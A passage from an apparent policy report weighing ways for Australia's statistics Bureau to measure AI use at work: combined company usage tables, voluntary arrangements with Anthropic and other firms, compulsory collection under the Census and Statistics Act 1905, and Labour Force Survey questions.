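Matching tables from several companies would improve coverage most, and parts of them exist. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) breaks down business use of ChatGPT by task, job title and industry. It treats mining, agriculture, health care and finance as separate sectors, so OpenAI could probably produce tables for sectors close to the MOU's priorities. Microsoft already has a privacy rule suited to such tables, under which Counts and colleagues published only figures based on at least five users from five business customers.

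Besides common definitions, the government would need each company's total volume to combine their figures. In the comparison by Bick and colleagues, designing computer systems made up 16.7 per cent of Claude use and 0.5 per cent of ChatGPT use. The simple average is 8.6 per cent, but weighting by Roy Morgan's counts of Australian users, most of whom use ChatGPT, gives 1.6 per cent. If companies want to keep their volumes secret, the Bureau could collect them and publish only the combined result.

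The MOU leaves the government free to make similar arrangements with other companies. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) recommends agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which have MOUs with Britain. Merchant mainly wants to secure Australia's access to the best models, but the same negotiations could cover usage data.

Official statisticians with access to Anthropic's systems could write their own questions, test the labels and take only totals. They could then publish an unflattering figure without waiting for the company to choose to release it. A voluntary arrangement would still depend on Anthropic's goodwill, and the results would cover only Claude until other companies joined.

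Collection under statistical law would remove that dependence. The Census and Statistics Act 1905 lets the Australian Statistician, who heads the Bureau, require information for official statistics, and it imposes strict duties of confidentiality. A legal duty to report could also cover Anthropic's rivals and keep the same series going for years. It could be hard to enforce where a foreign company holds the records overseas. Many people would object if the government collected their chats, so the Bureau would do better to require totals and specify how companies calculate them. Even then, no company could report use of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

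The Bureau could avoid most of these difficulties by asking workers directly, as Bick and colleagues did in the United States. The Labour Force Survey's sample includes roughly 450 accountants, enough to estimate what share of them use AI, give or take about five percentage points. The survey already records occupation and industry, so a few questions about tasks would show which accountants use AI and what they use it for. It would still miss AI hidden inside accounting software, which only the companies could count.
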